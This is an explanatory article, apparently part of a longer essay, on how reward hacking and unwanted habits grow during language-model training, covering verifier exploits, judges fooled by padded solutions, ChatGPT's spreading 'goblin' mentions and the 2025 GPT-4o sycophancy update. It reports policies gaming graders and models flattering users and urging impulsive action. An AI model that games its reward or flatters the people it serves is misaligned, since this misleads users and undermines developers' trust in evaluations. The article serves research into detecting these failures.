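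*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides answers into correct ones, exploits, and those that the verifier rejects. The share of answers accepted and the share that are exploits can rise together, and training does harm once the loss of correct answers outweighs the gain. Both the loss and the gain depend on the current policy, so training can be harmful at one point in a run and not at another. Prime Intellect similarly argues that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards.

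### Three explanations of a jump

The simplest explanation for a sudden change is slow growth from a tiny base. Under the growth equation, a rare feature facing constant pressure stays almost invisible for most of a run and then climbs steeply. The simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to coding runs supports this explanation. It assigns a small positive probability even to behaviors that never appeared in the starting samples. It closely predicted the median onset of cheating without adding new strategies or suddenly changing the grader, so the jumps in those runs, at least, need no further explanation.

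It's harder to say whether this account covers the late rise that Liu, Yu and colleagues saw, because the two versions of the growth equation imply very different starting shares of misleading answers. They report the evaluator's average score, not that share, so suppose for illustration that the share rose from 10% to 90% over 200 steps and passed 50% at step 850. Under plain policy gradient, the starting share would be just under 1%, high enough to find in a few hundred samples. Under the logistic version, it would be about one in 130 million. The policy can have written at most about 7 million answers by step 850, so at that rate it probably wouldn't have produced even one misleading answer for training to reinforce.

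Liu, Yu and colleagues think the policies probably discovered an effective strategy after enough exploration. This is plausible when a trick works only as a combination of habits. If it needs three habits that each appear independently in 1% of answers, all three appear together in one answer in a million. Wu and Tang's models also returned with a different kind of edit from the one they had tried first. But discovery can't replace growth as an explanation, because training still has to make a successful exploit common after a policy first writes it. The two accounts differ on how much of the quiet period was spent waiting for a discovery and how much was growth too small to see.

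Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggest that rarity matters, but they don't establish which kind of rarity. In their 24 core runs, exploitation rose sharply in none of the 112 cases where a pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, in two of 112 at 1.2%, and in seven of 112 at 4.0%. Chance would produce a trend that strong about 6% of the time.

The remaining possibility is that the judge's errors increase sharply once a feature passes a certain level. Suppose a judge catches most mistakes in solutions of up to 35 steps but misses most of them in longer ones. If solutions average 20 steps with a standard deviation of 5, only about one in 700 is long enough to benefit. If something else, such as a reward for the share of correct steps, raises the average to 30, about one in six is long enough. Growth would then speed up abruptly, even though the feature was already common and the policy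 had not discovered a new behavior.

Rahman and colleagues' explaining judge, which missed more errors in longer solutions, may have had a threshold of this kind. But they don't report its accuracy at each length, and a gradual decline in accuracy would also have encouraged padding. A threshold poorly explains the extra problems that policies added to their solutions. The judge grades either the right problem or the wrong one, so the average reward rises in proportion to the share of solutions that use the trick.

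None of the three explanations has been established for the late jump in the 1,200-step runs. Slow growth should be the default explanation because it happens under any constant bonus, while the other two need something extra. That default would be wrong if large samples from the starting model contained no misleading answers.

### Measurements that would tell them apart

Once a run is over and researchers know what the exploit looks like, the easiest test is to sample several thousand answers from the starting model and count how many contain it. If none of 10,000 answers do, the true share is very probably below 0.03%, which would rule out the 1% starting share in the illustration above. Repeating the count at every saved checkpoint would show whether the exploit had been growing more common for hundreds of steps or had appeared shortly before the jump.

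A second test is to restart training several times from a checkpoint saved before the jump, with a different random seed each time.

| Measurement | Slow growth | Discovery | Threshold in the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit in the starting model's answers | Rare but present | Absent even from large samples | Feature may already be common |
| Restarts from before the jump | Jump at similar steps | Jump at scattered steps, or never | Jump at a similar level of the feature |
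| Fixed judge tested on more and more of the feature | No sharp bend in its errors | No sharp bend in its errors | Sharp bend near the level where growth sped up |

Real runs could mix these patterns. When a feature is very rare, its early growth also depends on luck, so restarts from an early checkpoint would give varied results even under slow growth. Restarting from several checkpoints would help, because the variation should shrink once the policy writes the exploit regularly.

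The test in the last row of the table requires no training. Researchers can take wrong solutions, pad them to different lengths without correcting the errors, and record how often the judge accepts them. For the 1,200-step runs, they would also have to test the large evaluator, because its score is the one that jumped.

Sudden changes may also be visible in a model's weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math prompts that contained a loophole. The reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. Without the loophole, the model's score peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The researchers compared the main direction of weight movement by step 20 with that by step 80. In a run without exploitation,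 the similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the direction did not change. In the exploiting run, it was about 0.2 lower on average and below 0.1 in some layers.

A sharp turn would be expected if training had switched to a new strategy, whereas steady growth of one habit should keep the weights moving in the same direction. But the reward had leveled off between the two checkpoints, so comparing them doesn't show whether the turn came before or after the exploit spread. Measuring the direction every few steps would show the order.

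Researchers could also test what the policy has learned about its judge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) proposes that before exploitation becomes visible, training teaches a model to assess whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the proxy will accept it. If these abilities improved steadily before the exploit appeared, the sudden change would have a gradual cause.

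All of these tests require saved checkpoints and answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues' full runs took about 120 hours each. Five restarts from step 600 to step 1,000 would therefore take about 200 hours, compared with 500 hours for five new runs of 1,000 steps.

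## Creature words and flattery in ChatGPT

People outside a company usually can't restart a commercial model's training or count words at its checkpoints. They see only its releases, which are often months apart. OpenAI has explained how two habits spread in ChatGPT. Mentions of goblins and gremlins increased over several releases, and flattery increased within a single release.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

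In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors, and the increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

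ChatGPT may have started using creature words earlier. The language blogger Ace Linguist (2026) searched old ChatGPT conversations and found that the words seemed to first appear with GPT-4o, though some of the chats may have used GPT-4.5.

OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses.

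The Nerdy instructions encouraged whimsy but didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to promote the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. With 21 datasets, chance alone would make 16 or more favor the creatures about 1% of the time. Like the win rates for formatting, this consistency doesn't show how large the bonus was, and some of it may have been for the playful style around the word. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the answer again would measure the effect of the word alone, as the paired tests did for bold text.

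### Growth without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. During training, OpenAI tracked creature words in answers written with and without those instructions, and their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from prompts with the instructions to prompts without them.

The toy model gives this result if training raises the log-odds of the word by the same amount on every prompt. If 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of other answers mention a goblin, adding 1.1 to the log-odds roughly triples both rates, to 2.9% and 0.06%. A user who gets Nerdy answers would notice the increase far sooner.

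Figures for the released models show a much less even spread. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. If the rate outside Nerdy grew as it did for the default, Nerdy answers used the word about three times as often as other answers under GPT-5.2, compared with 78 times as often under GPT-5.4.

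OpenAI doesn't explain why the growth was even in training but uneven between releases. The training samples without the Nerdy prompt may have come from different tasks than those users bring to ChatGPT. The other personalities may also have had their own rewards, and a reward for brisk, professional answers would presumably discourage mentions of goblins. The order of the increases suggests that the habit transferred most easily to styles that resembled Nerdy.

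### Reused samples and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. This drop doesn't show that the model had changed, because goblin mentions would fall by about two-thirds without retraining if Nerdy users moved to other personalities and saw goblins mentioned as often as other users did.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. The company added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

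OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned a high reward contained a goblin, so goblins became more common in the model's answers. Developers then reused model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the word more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with the other creatures on the Codex list. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

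Whether such a loop keeps amplifying a feature depends on how much of the data is reused. Suppose a word naturally appears in 1 of 10,000 answers, reinforcement learning multiplies its frequency by five, and the next model starts with the word's frequency in its fine-tuning data.

| Share of fine-tuning data from the previous model | First release | Second release | Third release | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
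| 10% | 5 | 7 | 8 | levels off at 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 40 | keeps growing until the word is common |

*Answers with the word, per 10,000.*

The habit compounds from one release to the next when the growth factor times the share of data reused is above 1, which here means reusing more than 20% of the data. Iterative preference optimization compounds similarly from one round to the next. The real threshold could be lower because developers tend to reuse their highest-scoring answers, in which a favored word would be more common than average.

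However, the rise in GPT-5.5 isn't clean evidence for the loop. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may have received both the contaminated examples and the Nerdy reward used for earlier models. Training one copy with the reward and filtered examples, and another with the unfiltered examples and no reward, would separate their effects. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, which is a sensible fix but changes both at once.

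### Why the evaluations missed it

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with ordinary bugs, which make an evaluation score drop sharply or a training metric spike. A goblin looks harmless in any single answer, as do the "feel free" closings in the planted-bias runs, and most evaluations grade one answer at a time.

Counting words across releases would have revealed ChatGPT's growing use of creature words, but only in a large sample. If "goblin" initially appeared in 1 of 10,000 answers, researchers who already suspected the word would need about 96,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 175% rise. To check 50,000 different words without too many false alarms, they would need roughly 400,000 answers from each model. ChatGPT's traffic easily provides that many, but typical evaluation sets are far smaller.

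The starting rate in that calculation is invented because OpenAI's written account gives no absolute rates. A 175% rise could be from 1 in a million answers to about 3, or from 1 in 100 to about 3. The account also doesn't give training steps, the size of the bonus or the share of fine-tuning data that contained the words. In the planted-word experiments, several rare words were appearing in half of all answers within 50 steps, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether mentions of goblins increased that abruptly within a run or gradually throughout it.

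### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery became obvious much faster than the creature words did. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

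The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

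A modest change in reward weights can make training increase flattery instead of reducing it. Suppose the primary reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.2 points and the user-feedback reward raises it by 0.3. If user feedback has 10% of the total weight, flattery loses 0.15 points overall and becomes rarer. At 50%, it gains 0.05 points and becomes more common. The switch happens at 40%. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

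*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* provides some independent evidence about what user reactions reward. It describes a Meta model for predicting "love" reactions, which gave high scores to warm, emotional answers, many of them farewells. The model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed this, and it decided to launch.

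The A/B tests were a weak check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback first among the things such tests measure, and the new reward was based on the same kind of data. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares the release decision to a training step, because the company keeps an update only if its user metrics improve. On this view, even an update trained without a biased reward could be selected for flattery.

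After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

### Agreement measured during training

OpenAI published no curve for the GPT-4o update, so the rise within one release could have been gradual over the training run. The best step-by-step measurements come from a much smaller model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps against an AI judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favor flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they wrote two rubrics with help from Claude Opus, one emphasizing the value and the other its opposite.

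They then gave each policy about 3,300 messages in which a user makes a claim, and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. They told a separate grader in advance whether each claim was valid, so agreeing with a correct user didn't count as sycophancy.

Policies trained on the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately more often than the others, by 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. The gap widened at a nearly constant rate of 0.24 to 0.30 points per 100 steps. The toy model predicts no slow start for a behavior this common. At the end, the rates of inappropriate agreement were 39.9% for policies trained on the emphasizing rubrics, 36.9% for the others and 37.9% with a neutral judge.

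The effect is small considering how blunt some of the rubrics were. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was only 6 points. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", and the user compliance rubric penalized any disagreement. The learning rate was low and the model saw only 16 prompts per step, so a commercial run could change a model much more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing the value raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Their main result therefore shows that a judge can cause this growth, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

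A broad trait can also shift abruptly during training without any judge. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint a moral verdict as its own earlier answer, then had the user either state the opposite opinion or make a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the opposing opinion initially raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points more than the neutral remark did. The gap grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps, as instruction-style text entered the late part of pretraining. Later training raised the average gap in some models and lowered it in others, and it largely determined which questions a model would reverse its answer on.

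*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also finds that much of the sycophancy comes early. Across three open model families and three tests, models had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during its final stage of reinforcement learning.

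These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, since open recipes don't include a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. But they suggest that such a reward would act on a tendency that was already common. It could reinforce flattery from the start of training, while an unusual word might first have to appear by chance.

### What people outside the lab could see

A rare word is easy to count, but a small test can miss it. Just before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described an hour of tests on five GPT models, with ten answers per prompt. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in response to an open question about fantasy and adventure. The tester took these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, but conceded the point in a note added when OpenAI's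 explanation appeared.

The tests were too small to support that conclusion. If a word appears in 1 of 1,000 answers, 99% of ten-answer samples won't contain it. Prompts that ask for a single word also leave no room for the metaphors in which the goblins appeared. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena comparisons, had far more data and confirmed the habit from outside OpenAI by plotting creature words across GPT models.

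Flattery is easier to notice than creature words but harder to measure. Many users noticed it within days because it affected ordinary conversations. Measuring it requires deciding whether the user deserved agreement. Small tests can also miss it. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, though a reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. If a model flattered users in a fifth of conversations, five tests would find no flattery about a third of the time.

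Outsiders could not have identified the reward responsible in either case, because they had no access to the training answers or their scores. OpenAI could undo most of the flattery by restoring the previous GPT-4o, but it had no recent goblin-free model to restore, and the creature words were already in the training data for the next one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6, 2026. That was more than three months after it had explained the source of the goblin references.
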